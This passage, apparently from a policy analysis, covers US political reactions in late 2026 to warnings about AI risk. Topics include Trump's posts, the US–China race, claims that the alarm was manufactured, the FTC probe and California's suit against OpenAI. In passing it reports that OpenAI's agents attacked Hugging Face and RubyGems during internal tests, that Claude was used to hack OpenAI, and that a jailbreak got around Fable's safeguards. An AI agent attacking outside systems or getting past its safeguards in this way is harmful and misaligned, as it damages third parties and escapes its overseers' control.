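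Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer SpaceXAI, replied to the September essay with "Dario is right." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also agreed, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness." He wanted the US government to help with international coordination. He later explained that by pacing he meant progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be," not that it should stop.

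That standard is very loose, because outsiders do not know how fast a company would otherwise have gone, and the company could describe almost any delay as pacing. But three competitors had now said publicly that the race was too fast, and a president who wanted it to continue could hardly ignore them.

### What Trump wrote

Trump first responded in Ireland on September 13, when he called people who wanted to slow AI down a negative force, according to Stan's *‘I am the Hoax Buster’* (2026). The next day, a Monday, he posted about the subject six times on Truth Social, according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026), an AFP report.

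Trump wrote, "There is a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers," and said "the only one that is happy about it is China." He ended with "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" but did not explain what winning would mean. He also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy".

Raw Story's *Trump crowns himself 'hoax buster' in cryptic post spree downplaying AI apocalypse* (2026) reported that three of the posts came within 20 minutes of one another. In the first, Trump called AI's critics "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause" and promised that people would soon find out who they were working for. He began the second with "I am the Hoax Buster" and mocked the idea that robots would march into American cities. In the third, he compared the warnings to global warming, the Russia investigation and his impeachments,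 and blamed "Radical Left Dumocrats" for all of them.

Trump also attacked "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers" and accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel". He wrote that AI needed no control or guardrails except "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the country already had one.

The same day, Trump called Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, during Huang's live interview at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles. Huang put him on speakerphone. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reported that Trump told an audience of thousands of executives, investors and founders that "the robots will not be taking over."

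Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, agreed with Trump that there was too much alarm about AI. Huang knows the industry well, but Nvidia would sell fewer chips if AI companies slowed down. His agreement is therefore weaker evidence than a warning from a company head who stands to lose by giving it.

### Whom Trump was answering

Trump was mainly answering the company heads. The Associated Press described the posts as a response to Amodei, Altman and Musk, and his question about industry leaders who want regulation fits only them. He singled out Amodei but did not mention Coxon in the passages the press quoted. "Leakers" might have been a criticism of employees who speak out, although Coxon had published warnings and opinions, not company documents.

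The other target was the opposition to data centers, which Trump had already criticized before Coxon resigned. In Grabien's *Trump*, a clip on a news video site, he said by early August that many people thought the resistance was "China-oriented" and that China was spending a lot of money to promote it. Childs (2026), in *Trump Lashes Out at Data Centre Opponents*, reported on September 1 that Trump had accused these opponents of wanting to end up "backwards and poor".

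Trump's mockery of the idea of an AI takeover was a newer theme, and Coxon was partly responsible for it. His thread had set off much of the previous week's talk of extinction, and Amodei had told CNN the day before the posts that he mostly agreed with Coxon. Trump would probably have attacked opponents of data centers that month anyway, but he would have had much less reason to talk about robots without Coxon and the company heads.

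Coxon wrote about systems that could hack anything, and Amodei about a swarm of software agents spreading through the internet. Neither had predicted marching robots, and the dangers they described could arise without any, so making fun of robots does not address their concerns.

Trump was also wrong to blame only the radical left. Senators Hawley and Blackburn, both Republicans, were sponsoring a bill to test frontier models, and Musk is not a left-wing Democrat. The quoted posts contain no evidence of who organized the alleged conspiracy or how. Trump promised that these details would come out soon.

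### How much a lead over China is worth

There was a serious argument behind the insults. Better AI could improve a country's hacking, weapons and scientific research at the same time. If the United States slows down and China does not, China may build the dangerous systems only slightly later than the United States would have, and American law cannot reach the Chinese government. The United States would then have given up its lead for little gain in safety.

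The size of that lead matters to the argument. Trump said in January that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot". *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI* (Tuquero, 2026), a PolitiFact fact check, rated this claim half true. Industry leaders and experts estimated that Chinese models were only a few months behind, but the United States had a much larger lead in the number and quality of AI chips.

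A short lead is easier to lose, which makes Trump's worry more reasonable, but it is also worth less because the other side soon catches up. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years after 1945, far longer than a few months, and the Soviet Union still built its own and took control of eastern Europe.

AI might be different, because it can speed up its own development. Suppose the best models in both countries double in ability every six months and China is six months behind. The best American models are then always twice as capable. If progress speeds up until ability doubles every month, the same six-month lead makes them 64 times as capable. This is the best reason to think that whoever wins AI might win, and there were some signs that AI was speeding up its own development. In the week of the posts, Hashim and colleagues reported Anthropic's estimate that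 its models were already leading more than 25% of the company's research and development.

But this reason for racing is also Amodei's first reason for slowing down. If models improve 64-fold in six months, people have very little time to find out whether they can still control them. A country that won the race but lost control of its models would gain nothing. Trump's slogan depends on control being easy, which Hubinger and other safety researchers deny.

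A lead also lasts only as long as the secrets behind it stay secret. Hashim and colleagues reported in the same issue that security researchers had used Claude to hack into OpenAI and gained access to many of its algorithmic secrets. Chinese spies could try the same thing, and if they succeeded, faster American progress would help China almost as much as the United States. Trump was right to worry about leaks, but requiring AI companies to improve their security would protect the lead more than name-calling.

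The argument also depends on how much the companies slow down. Suppose the lead is four months and American developers work at 90% of their usual speed for a year. They lose 1.2 months of progress and remain almost three months ahead, even if China does not slow down. A complete halt would use up the lead in four months. Amodei and Altman were asking for something like the 10% slowdown, so Trump's argument is much stronger against the Sanders–Casar pause than against their proposals.

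### Would China hold back?

According to Trump, Xi Jinping had just said that his government would not obstruct AI. Stan pointed out that Trump gave no source for this. Without Xi's original words, it is hard to tell whether he rejected all limits or only praised AI in general terms.

The day before, on September 13, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, had written in an article that AI endangered China's national security and that foreign powers could use it to threaten social order. He named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5-Cyber as models with advanced hacking abilities, and called AI "the main battleground for global technological competition".

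Chen's article does not refute Trump. Chen was worried about American models, and a security minister who fears a rival's weapons may well want his own country to build better ones. The article also gives some support to Trump's remark about who would be happy, since China would have fewer American hacking tools to fear if American companies slowed down.

It does show that Beijing takes the dangers seriously enough to want something from Washington. Most arms control begins that way. Xi was due at the White House the following week, and Altman and Huang were both going to the state dinner, so Altman's request for international coordination was well timed. To find out whether China would hold back, Trump could have asked Xi for a specific commitment, such as not letting AI agents attack the other country's power grid.

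Julian Gewirtz argued in Transformer that week that the United States would have to fix its AI rules at home before it could persuade China to cooperate. He seems right about inspections, because American officials can hardly ask China to open its laboratories to testers when they cannot require the same of OpenAI. But a country that has already slowed down has less to offer in exchange. The best bargaining position is probably a law that lets the government test and restrict models but leaves the limits open until China agrees to similar ones.

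### Data centers and growth

Trump called AI and data centers "the Greatest Economic Development Engine in History". According to figures Childs cited from the research group Data Centre Watch, companies canceled 75 data center projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. Each canceled project meant fewer construction jobs and less tax revenue for the place where it would have been built.

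Trump gave the example of Google, which he said wanted to build "a massive Plant in Finland" because it was too hard to get permits in the United States. Google had announced a week earlier that it would invest €13 billion in data centers at four Finnish sites. Stan noted that Trump cited no statement from Google about permits. Companies also choose sites for cheap power, a cool climate and nearness to customers, so the investment alone does not prove that Google chose Finland because of US permits.

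Even if data center permits were the reason, they have little to do with frontier AI. Local governments and residents decide most disputes about where a data center can go, and they mostly argue about electricity, water and noise. None of the three testing and shutdown bills would have stopped a company from building a data center. Trump treated the two movements as a single conspiracy, which made a law against catastrophic hacking look like an attack on construction jobs.

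The link is real in one respect, because companies that train new models more slowly need fewer chips and buildings, at least for a while. Investors evidently thought so too. Stocks slipped on the morning of September 14, which the Associated Press attributed to the prospect of a slower build-out. The drop was a response to the company heads' calls for a slowdown more than to Trump's posts, and it does not show whether investors believed in an AI takeover.

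The cost of slowing down also has to be weighed against the cost of an accident. If Amodei's swarm did hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, it would cost more than all the projects canceled that winter. His figure is speculative, but an estimate of AI's economic effect should include possible losses as well as growth. Trump had said by early August that AI was "mostly good", which implies that some of it was not.

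### Why company heads would ask for regulation

Trump's question about industry leaders was a good one, because companies usually fight regulation and one that asks for it deserves some suspicion. Often the motive is to burden smaller competitors. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, supported the 2009 law that let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco, and its rivals complained that limits on advertising would protect the market leader. So Trump was mistaken if he thought that no industry leader had ever supported regulation.

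But this kind of self-interest does not fit the rest of his sentence, where Trump said strong rules would cause "oblivion and bankruptcy". Rules that protected the companies' profits would not bankrupt them. If he was right, the companies' leaders were asking for something against their own interest, most likely because they were afraid.

A third possibility, which Coxon described, is that no company wants to be the only one to slow down. The economist Thomas Schelling explained this kind of problem using ice hockey players. They went without helmets because wearing one put them at a slight disadvantage, yet many would have voted for a rule requiring everyone to wear one. A rule that slowed every AI company would hurt them somewhat without ruining them, and it makes sense for them to want one whether or not their motives are selfless.

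Like David Sacks, Vice President JD Vance told the companies to restrain themselves instead of asking for a law, though he sounded more worried than the president. "If you're going to create Frankenstein, don't come to the government," he said, and he told anyone who was building one to stop. Stan counted Vance among those who backed Trump. Vance did agree with Trump on regulation, but his advice makes sense only if the danger might be real, and Trump had just called it a hoax.

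### The quarrel with Anthropic

Trump argued that he was a sufficient guardrail, writing that his administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. He was referring to a long dispute in which the Pentagon had tried to label Anthropic a security risk. Relations then improved for a time in 2026. *AI 165 in our image*, a newsletter issue posted on the forum LessWrong, attributed the improvement partly to Mythos, whose hacking skills made the company useful to the government.

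Mythos then became another source of conflict. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* described how the White House intervened over the model's deployment without specific legal authority or a fixed threshold for doing so. Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request, but that would have made a difficult relationship worse. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, called the arrangement "informal" and "highly improvised".

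The June order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable and Mythos went further. According to thezvi's *AI #173*, it came at 5:23 p.m. on a Friday. The administration had learned from Amazon of a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, and gave this as the reason for the order. Officials called Amodei, who explained why he saw no need to shut the model down. They complained that he was not taking the problem seriously enough. Anthropic staff flew to Washington and met with the administration the following Monday.

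This history helps explain why Trump's attack on Amodei was so personal. In June Amodei told the government that it was overreacting to a danger, and in September he told the public that the government was doing too little about a bigger one. Trump could reasonably find this irritating. The two positions are compatible, since a person can think that one jailbreak is minor and still fear what models will be able to do in a year, but they made it easy for Trump to call Amodei a hypocrite.

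The June order is also the best evidence for Trump's claim about a strong president. His administration took two of the world's most powerful models off the market without waiting for Congress, and none of the bills then under discussion would have worked faster. But the order weakens his claim of a hoax. Trump could answer that he had acted against people who might misuse a model, not against a model acting on its own. That distinction is real, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face a month later were not following any hacker's orders.

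The attack on Hugging Face also shows the limits of relying on a president. Trump was in office at the time and did not prevent it. A president can only act on what he knows, and Trump knew about the jailbreak in June because Amazon had passed it on. The FRONTIER Act's requirement to report incidents within 72 hours would have given him such information routinely, which a strong president would find useful.

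Trump's term ends in January 2029. If the only guardrail is the president's judgment, people who trust Trump with that power have to trust his successor with it too, including a Democrat who might want to stop far more than he did. A law would at least limit what either could do.

### How others responded

On the day of the posts, Microsoft published a code of conduct under which models "should remain subordinate to humanity", and Volker Türk, the United Nations human rights chief, warned of "unprecedented risks". An anonymous source told the Associated Press that Trump and Altman had met the week before the posts, at the Republican midterm convention in Dallas. What they discussed is not public.

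In Congress, Speaker Mike Johnson sided with Trump, and Democrats repeated their calls for a law. Johnson had announced a White House meeting on AI. It is unconfirmed whether that meeting took place, but AI executives attended one in Washington on September 29 that may have been it. Former President Barack Obama wrote that voluntary standards from a handful of companies "won't be enough".

Some Republicans in close races distanced themselves from the president. Senator Susan Collins of Maine wanted to balance AI's promise with its risks. Mike Rogers, the party's Senate candidate in Michigan, wrote that "we must slow down development of AI." In Colorado, a political group that Trump had funded was attacking a Democrat for supporting data centers, although Trump's posts had attributed opposition to data centers to a conspiracy.

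Polls help explain why. In surveys that Hashim and colleagues collected, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and 17% of Trump's voters thought this was almost certain, the same share as among Kamala Harris's voters. Sixty percent of respondents wanted to slow AI development to make it safe, even if China got ahead.

Hashim concluded from this that Trump's position would eventually hurt him politically. It may, but the same article reported that AI ranked only 22nd among voters' concerns. People who tell pollsters they fear extinction put little pressure on a president if they vote on other issues, such as grocery prices. A serious accident could change the ranking quickly.

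Trump did not change his position that month. On September 21 he again ridiculed the people who had said "We'll all be dead" and said that robots would not be attacking anyone soon, according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026). In *President Trump Says AI Will Be Bigger Than the Internet*, written for the conservative site Townhall, Bolt (2026) interpreted the same post as a wish to encourage innovation while "ensuring accountability". Trump had not said to whom the companies would be accountable, or under what law.

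## Claims that the alarm was manufactured or that new laws were unneeded

For days before Trump posted about a conspiracy, his former AI czar David Sacks and other conservatives had been saying that someone had organized the alarm over AI. Writers on the left also distrusted the AI companies, but they thought Congress was panicking when officials could use existing laws.

### The theory on Sacks's podcast

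Sacks co-hosts *All-In*, a podcast by technology investors. According to *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026), the hosts spent much of their first episode after Coxon's thread portraying the reaction as a campaign by "doomers", a mocking name for people who expect AI to end in catastrophe. Basu had earlier reported in Axios that they suggested it was a "psyop", or psychological operation, tied to the election season and to the threat that open-source AI posed to the big companies. Sacks also spoke of a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. By September 16, he was suggesting that someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation, according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026).

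Sacks's opinion mattered because Trump listened to him. He had left his White House job but still co-chaired the president's science council, and another *All-In* host, David Friedberg, was a member. In the spring the White House had considered a 90-day review of new frontier models. Basu wrote that Trump weakened the plan after Sacks and industry leaders warned that three months was far too long in such a fast-moving field.

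### Money from Anthropic's allies

The best-documented part of the theory concerns money. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, reported for the Washington Examiner that allies of Anthropic back organizations that warn about AI's possible harms. Some of these ties have been public for years. Jaan Tallinn, one of Skype's first engineers, led Anthropic's first investment round in 2021, and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz invested in it. Both are also among the largest donors to AI safety work. Moskovitz's foundation, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has funded the Center for AI Safety and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. Tarbell funds newsroom fellowships and publishes Transformer, where Hashim and colleagues argued that Trump's position on AI would hurt him politically.

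Anthropic also announced a $20 million gift in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Brad Carson, a former congressman who helped found that group, was also president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which asked for changes to the FRONTIER Act. Lawmakers should know about these connections when such groups recommend a law that Anthropic would like.

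But these ties do not explain where the alarm came from. Open Philanthropy funded AI safety work years before Anthropic existed, and in 2017 it gave $30 million to OpenAI. Its donors more likely invested in Anthropic because they were worried about AI than the other way round. Some of the groups they have funded also want policies that would hurt Anthropic's business. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has received money from Tallinn and Moskovitz's foundation, wants an international limit on the training runs that Anthropic depends on.

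The other side had more money. Sacks endorsed a midterm election operation of more than $100 million, which Basu said was meant to advance Trump's AI agenda and punish candidates who favored tougher rules. Trump's own officials had doubts about Sacks's interests and "privately researched" him to see whether he could profit personally from blocking regulation, according to Kaloi (2026) in *Wall Street Journal Reports Officials Researched David Sacks*. That does not mean they found anything. Still, anyone who dismisses the warnings because of who paid for them would have to dismiss the reassurances for the same reason.

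### Did anyone plan the resignation?

The evidence that someone planned Coxon's resignation is much weaker. On September 10, Bolt wrote in Townhall that there was more to the story (*The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*, 2026). The most specific claim came two weeks later, when the technology publication Pirate Wires reported on X that DEY., a public relations firm that represents many prominent AI safety advocates, had booked Coxon's interviews (*Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public*, 2026). Coxon had insisted that he was not working with any outside organization.

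Coxon could have truthfully denied having outside help and then hired the firm, since his thread reached 100 million people overnight and he may have needed a publicist. A second claim, from one anonymous source, would be more serious. The source told Pirate Wires that the firm had booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to coincide with Coxon's announcement. If so, the firm probably knew beforehand when Coxon would speak. The post included no response from Coxon, Soares or the firm. Even if the source is right, this would show that campaigners helped someone who agreed with them get attention, not that Anthropic staged the resignation or that Coxon was lying about his fears.

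Ben Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with roughly human abilities in all areas, also thought the publicity was organized. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026), he wrote that Coxon had belonged to the effective altruist network before he worked at either company. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many consider AI a leading threat. Goertzel considered Coxon a "long-time AGI doomer" who chose his moment, not a programmer frightened by his own work, though he thought Coxon's fears seemed "heartfelt".

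If Goertzel is right about Coxon's past, Coxon expected disaster before he joined the companies, so his thread is weaker evidence of what he saw there. It is still good evidence of what the people around him believed, because Hubinger and Marks, neither of whom had just resigned, confirmed that part.

Coxon answered the charge of self-interest by telling Mills that he had given up his Anthropic shares by leaving. Rules that protected the biggest companies might make his OpenAI shares more valuable, but he was asking for a temporary ban on improving models, which would probably make those shares worth less.

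He also criticized Anthropic in ways that a company staging a resignation would be unlikely to choose. During a question-and-answer session on X on September 15, he said its leaders had largely started the latest race toward self-improving AI because they thought it was inevitable, and that this had pushed OpenAI to drop side projects such as its video generator, Sora. He also thought Anthropic's leaders were too suspicious of both China and the US government to believe negotiations could succeed. These remarks come from 凤凰网科技's *因“末日警告”走红 前研究员批评Anthropic* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider report.

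The order of events also looks more like a series of reactions than a plan. Benton brought his own essay forward only because Coxon had spoken, and the warning came at an awkward time for Anthropic's planned share sale. OpenAI itself had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

### Rules that burden rivals

Conservatives had a better argument about who would profit from regulation. On *Fox News Sunday* on September 13, Mollie Hemingway, the editor-in-chief of The Federalist, said the companies at the top wanted "to keep everybody else out" (transcript in LaChance's *Mollie Hemingway*, 2026). She called this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its own regulation and uses it for its own benefit. The next day, Bolt's *Congress Wants to Hand Big AI a Government-Protected Monopoly* (2026) made a similar case on Townhall.

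Hemingway went further, wrongly saying that the six or seven top "AI oligarchs" were all aligned with the Democratic Party. Elon Musk, who endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown, spent more than $250 million to help elect Trump and other Republicans in 2024, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, sat on Trump's science council. Hemingway also said it was "totally legitimate to be concerned about AI", which Trump had not conceded.

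Her economic point is sound, because compliance costs take a larger share of a small company's revenue. If an annual safety audit cost $5 million, it would take about 0.06% of the revenue of a company that brings in $8 billion, but more than 8% for a challenger that brings in $60 million.

How much this matters depends on the bill. The FRONTIER Act would require an audit of that challenger only if it had also spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years. The audit would then add about 1.5% to its average yearly development costs, which is unlikely to keep it out of the market. The act's most expensive duty, hiring a licensed verifier, would apply only to the largest developers. The Sanders–Casar bill fits Hemingway's description better, because it would require every company that built advanced AI to get a charter, and a large company can afford to wait for one.

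The podcast hosts' claim about open-source AI does not fit most of the bills either. The kill switch bill and the FRONTIER Act do little about models whose weights people have already downloaded, so they would be ineffective against open-source rivals.

### The American Prospect's case against panic

Wimbish and Dayen (2026) made the case from the left in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, published in the progressive magazine The American Prospect. They wrote that Coxon's warning had created "the most hostile setting for sound public policy: mass panic." In their subtitle, they asked why anyone should panic "when you could just use existing laws".

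Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their AI bill a year before Coxon resigned, and the FRONTIER Act followed a long public draft that its sponsors had revised, so Congress did not write the main AI bills in a panic. Frightened legislatures do pass bad laws. Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the government had wrongly used it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. That risk is much lower when lawmakers have written and argued over the text before a scare.

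Three days later, the magazine published *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026), which urged Congress to rebuild the technical staff it lost in 1995, when Newt Gingrich was speaker of the House. Until then, members could ask Congress's own research agency, the Office of Technology Assessment, to study a new technology. Congress stopped funding the office but never repealed the law that created it, so reviving it would mainly take money. This would partly address Speaker Johnson's complaint that the companies understood AI better than Congress did, but hiring the experts would take time, and they could only advise.

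Wimbish and Dayen also suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic might want a slowdown because they were spending money so fast, and could cite safety as a respectable reason. This is plausible, since training a new model is expensive and a company could save a great deal if its rivals agreed to wait too. Altman's decision not to take OpenAI public that year is ambiguous evidence, because a company short of cash would normally want to sell shares, but one with bad accounts might prefer not to publish them. Even if the companies were short of money, they could still be right about the danger.

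### A slowdown as a cartel

Wimbish and Dayen's most important objection was that a coordinated slowdown could work as a cartel, an agreement among competitors to limit what they sell or how hard they compete. Amodei's essay suggested letting the biggest companies coordinate openly. Wimbish and Dayen pointed to signs that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already setting up a standards organization to regulate themselves, and called this "cartelization".

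A close precedent is the Justice Department's 1969 suit against the big American carmakers for conspiring to delay devices that reduced pollution. The companies had presented their arrangement as cooperative research, and they settled by agreeing to stop. AI companies could likewise agree, in the name of safety, to hold back improvements their customers wanted while charging the same prices.

AI companies could not count on safety as a defense under antitrust law. In 1978 an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court, arguing that the ban protected the public from dangerous buildings and bridges. The Court refused to weigh that argument because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. AI companies could probably share security research or publish common tests, but an agreement to train smaller models would be legally risky.

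The Prospect's two arguments partly conflict. If private coordination is dangerous and probably illegal, a slowdown that binds everyone needs a new law, or at least an exemption from antitrust law, which Benton had named as an obstacle for the same reason. A statute would also put officials in charge of how long the slowdown lasted. One possible compromise is the securities industry's model, in which a self-regulatory body works under a federal agency that must approve most of its rules. An AI standards body without such a supervisor would deserve Wimbish and Dayen's suspicion.

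### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

Federal and state officials soon tested the claim that existing law was enough. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and antitrust law, confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that the agency was examining possible consumer protection violations and wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

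The investigation had begun that summer, so Coxon's thread probably did not cause it. This supports the Prospect's argument, because an agency was already using an old law while Congress argued about new ones. Two former FTC officials, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, had said years earlier that the agency could act on AI without new legislation, according to AI Now Institute's *Experts say AI poses extinction level of risk as Congress seeks legislative response*. The demands also gave the government, months sooner, some of the access to company records that Gallego wanted for his select committee.

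The FTC relies on its power to stop "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A company deceives people if it makes a misleading claim that affects their choices, such as promising safeguards that it does not have. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The agency usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of this general rule, but it can order the company to change its conduct and seek fines if the company disobeys. Anthropic warned that the investigation might bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

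The rule against deception is easiest to enforce against companies that make promises, which gives developers a reason to promise less. A developer that breaks its own published safety policy may have deceived its customers. Once Anthropic had dropped its pledge to halt dangerous development, the FTC would have had a harder time treating a failure to halt as deception. A law that set the same minimum duties for every developer would remove this incentive.

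### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16 California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. A court could hold the company responsible even though the agents were in an internal test, because they damaged someone else's computers. In that respect the suit goes further than the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which restricts only releasing a model outside the company.

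But the state sued four months after the attack, and a lawsuit of this size can take years. By the time it ends, OpenAI will have replaced the models involved several times. The threat of damages may make other developers more careful in the meantime, which helps if the harm is small enough for a company to pay for.

Neither tool is much use against a dangerous model that nobody outside the company knows about. Suppose a developer has trained a model that can break into well-defended networks but has neither released it nor lied about it. The FTC could not point to a customer who had been deceived, or California to anyone who had been harmed. A judge can sometimes forbid a threatened harm, but the state would first have to learn that the model existed and prove that it was dangerous. No general law required developers to let the federal government test their models.

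A disaster in 1937 exposed the same gap in drug law. A Tennessee company sold a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent, and about 100 people died. Federal law did not require companies to test drugs for safety. Officials could seize the medicine only because its label called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol when it had none. The next year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. Lawmakers had been working on that bill since 1933, so the alarm helped pass a law they had already had time to improve.

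The policy researcher Asad Ramzanali told a House subcommittee in June 2025 that AI's harms "sometimes violate existing laws and sometimes require new regulations" (Ramzanali, 2025). That describes the harms better than the Prospect's subtitle does, and an incident that Wimbish and Dayen themselves mention illustrates it. OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software, two months before they attacked Hugging Face, but The Wall Street Journal did not report this until September 11. Existing law might let RubyGems sue for its losses. With a federal duty to report such incidents within 72 hours, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, officials might have learned of the first attack before the second. That would have required OpenAI to notice the first attack quickly, which it failed to do with the second.

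## From the September recess to December 2026

On September 16, the day before its recess, the House passed a bill about data centers and electricity prices that did not require anyone to test AI models. The Senate blocked it two weeks later. By early December, none of the bills that members of Congress had promoted after Coxon's warning had become law. Trump had said he did not mind guardrails but still opposed robust regulation. Anthropic had promised to rewrite part of its draft bill after safety advocates attacked it.

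### The data center electricity bill

Representatives Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, and Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, sponsored the Ratepayer Protection Act, which was meant to make large data centers pay for any new power lines and substations they need. A utility can recover those costs from all of its customers. If the upgrades cost $400 million and a million customers shared the cost equally, each would pay $400 over the life of the equipment, before interest.

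However, their bill would only require state regulators to consider such a rule. Regulators would have a year to start and two years to finish, and could then decide against it, according to Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026). Gold (2026) pointed out in the New York Times report *House Passes Bill Taking Aim at Data Center Electricity Costs* that Congress cannot force state regulators to follow federal standards when they set electricity rates. The process would still have some value, since a regulator that has to consider a rule in public must listen to consumer groups and explain its decision.

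The House passed the bill 417 to 3. Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026) named the three opponents as Democrats Summer Lee, Rashida Tlaib and Delia Ramirez, who had helped lead the August demand for hearings with AI executives. The bill met little opposition because it would only write into law parts of a White House pledge that more than 300 utilities, technology companies and others had already signed. Steelmakers dropped their objections once a committee limited the bill to data centers.

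It was also useful in a campaign. In a late August survey by the University of Massachusetts Amherst, 65% of respondents and 52% of Republicans said they would oppose an AI data center in their community. Evans and Castor were in close races.

A House committee approved the bill on July 21, seven weeks before Coxon's thread, so he did not inspire it (Davidson, 2026, *House committee approves data center energy bill*). The bill does nothing about AI safety, but some House Republicans mentioned it when Gold asked how they planned to respond to the alarm about AI that Coxon had helped cause.

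On September 17, Senator Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, the top Democrat on the energy committee, blocked an attempt to pass the bill without a vote, which requires every senator's consent (CBS News, *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans*). A motion to take up the bill failed on September 30, when it got 57 votes to 43 but needed 60. Four Democrats voted yes (Maggie Hassan, Amy Klobuchar, Jon Ossoff and Raphael Warnock), so all 53 Republicans must have too.

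Schumer called the bill "toothless" and wanted a law requiring data centers to cover their own costs. Thune said that Democrats had blocked it to deny Republicans a win before the election. His suspicion is reasonable, because almost every House Democrat had voted for the same text. But Schumer was right that the bill was weak, and a stronger law was possible. Congress cannot dictate state electricity rates, but it can impose requirements on the companies, and Heinrich had introduced a bill that would make them finance the grid equipment they need.

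Blocking the bill probably did little harm to consumers. *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* (Howland, 2026) reports that the research firm ClearView Energy Partners thought the bill would "largely reinforce" a change that states were already making. The Senate vote was a worse sign for AI safety laws. The bill had won 417 votes in the House and imposed almost no duties on anyone, but it could not get 60 votes in the Senate. A bill that let officials stop a model would have a harder time, at least so close to an election.

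### Trump's task force and his November statements

Trump met the leaders of the largest AI companies around the time of the Senate vote. The following Sunday, October 4, he announced a "Super Intelligence Force", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Its leader was Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who coordinates the country's spy agencies.

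Accounts of the task force's leadership differ slightly. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) said Clayton and the FTC chairman would run it together, while *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) listed Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (The News International, 2026) said four officials would head it, probably these four.

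Trump said the force would coordinate the government's work so that the United States led in AI, but he did not say what powers it would have. The force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

Without a new statute, the force has only the powers its members already hold. The FTC can demand documents, and the Treasury can restrict some American investment in Chinese AI. Clayton's agencies could warn AI companies about foreign hackers who want to steal their models. But the government's main AI testers work at the Commerce Department, so Clayton is better placed to lead a contest with China than to check whether an American model is safe. His agencies also do much of their work in secret, so they are unlikely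 to satisfy Benton's demand for disclosure.

Even without new powers, the force could usefully settle which official decides in an emergency and what evidence that official needs. Nobody had done this before the June order against Anthropic. By early December, however, the force had no confirmed output.

In September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong president. In early November he said, "I don't mind guardrails," as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026).

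These statements are compatible if Trump meant companies' own rules or a very light law, since politicians use "guardrails" for both. His condition about China rules out less than it seems to, because most of the testing and shutdown bills would slow American companies a little and none would leave them far behind. But he did not say which guardrails he would accept, and his later remark seems to exclude any that a company would find hard to follow.

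Trump's tone changed more than his policy. He had gone from calling the danger a hoax to admitting that AI had bad elements, but he is not known to have required tests, endorsed a bill or published the grounds on which his administration would stop a model. The best evidence of a tougher policy is the FTC's investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI, but that began in the summer, before he mocked the warnings. The new tone may still help a little in Congress, because a Republican senator who supports a modest safety law can now quote the president in its defense.

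### The bill that Anthropic circulated

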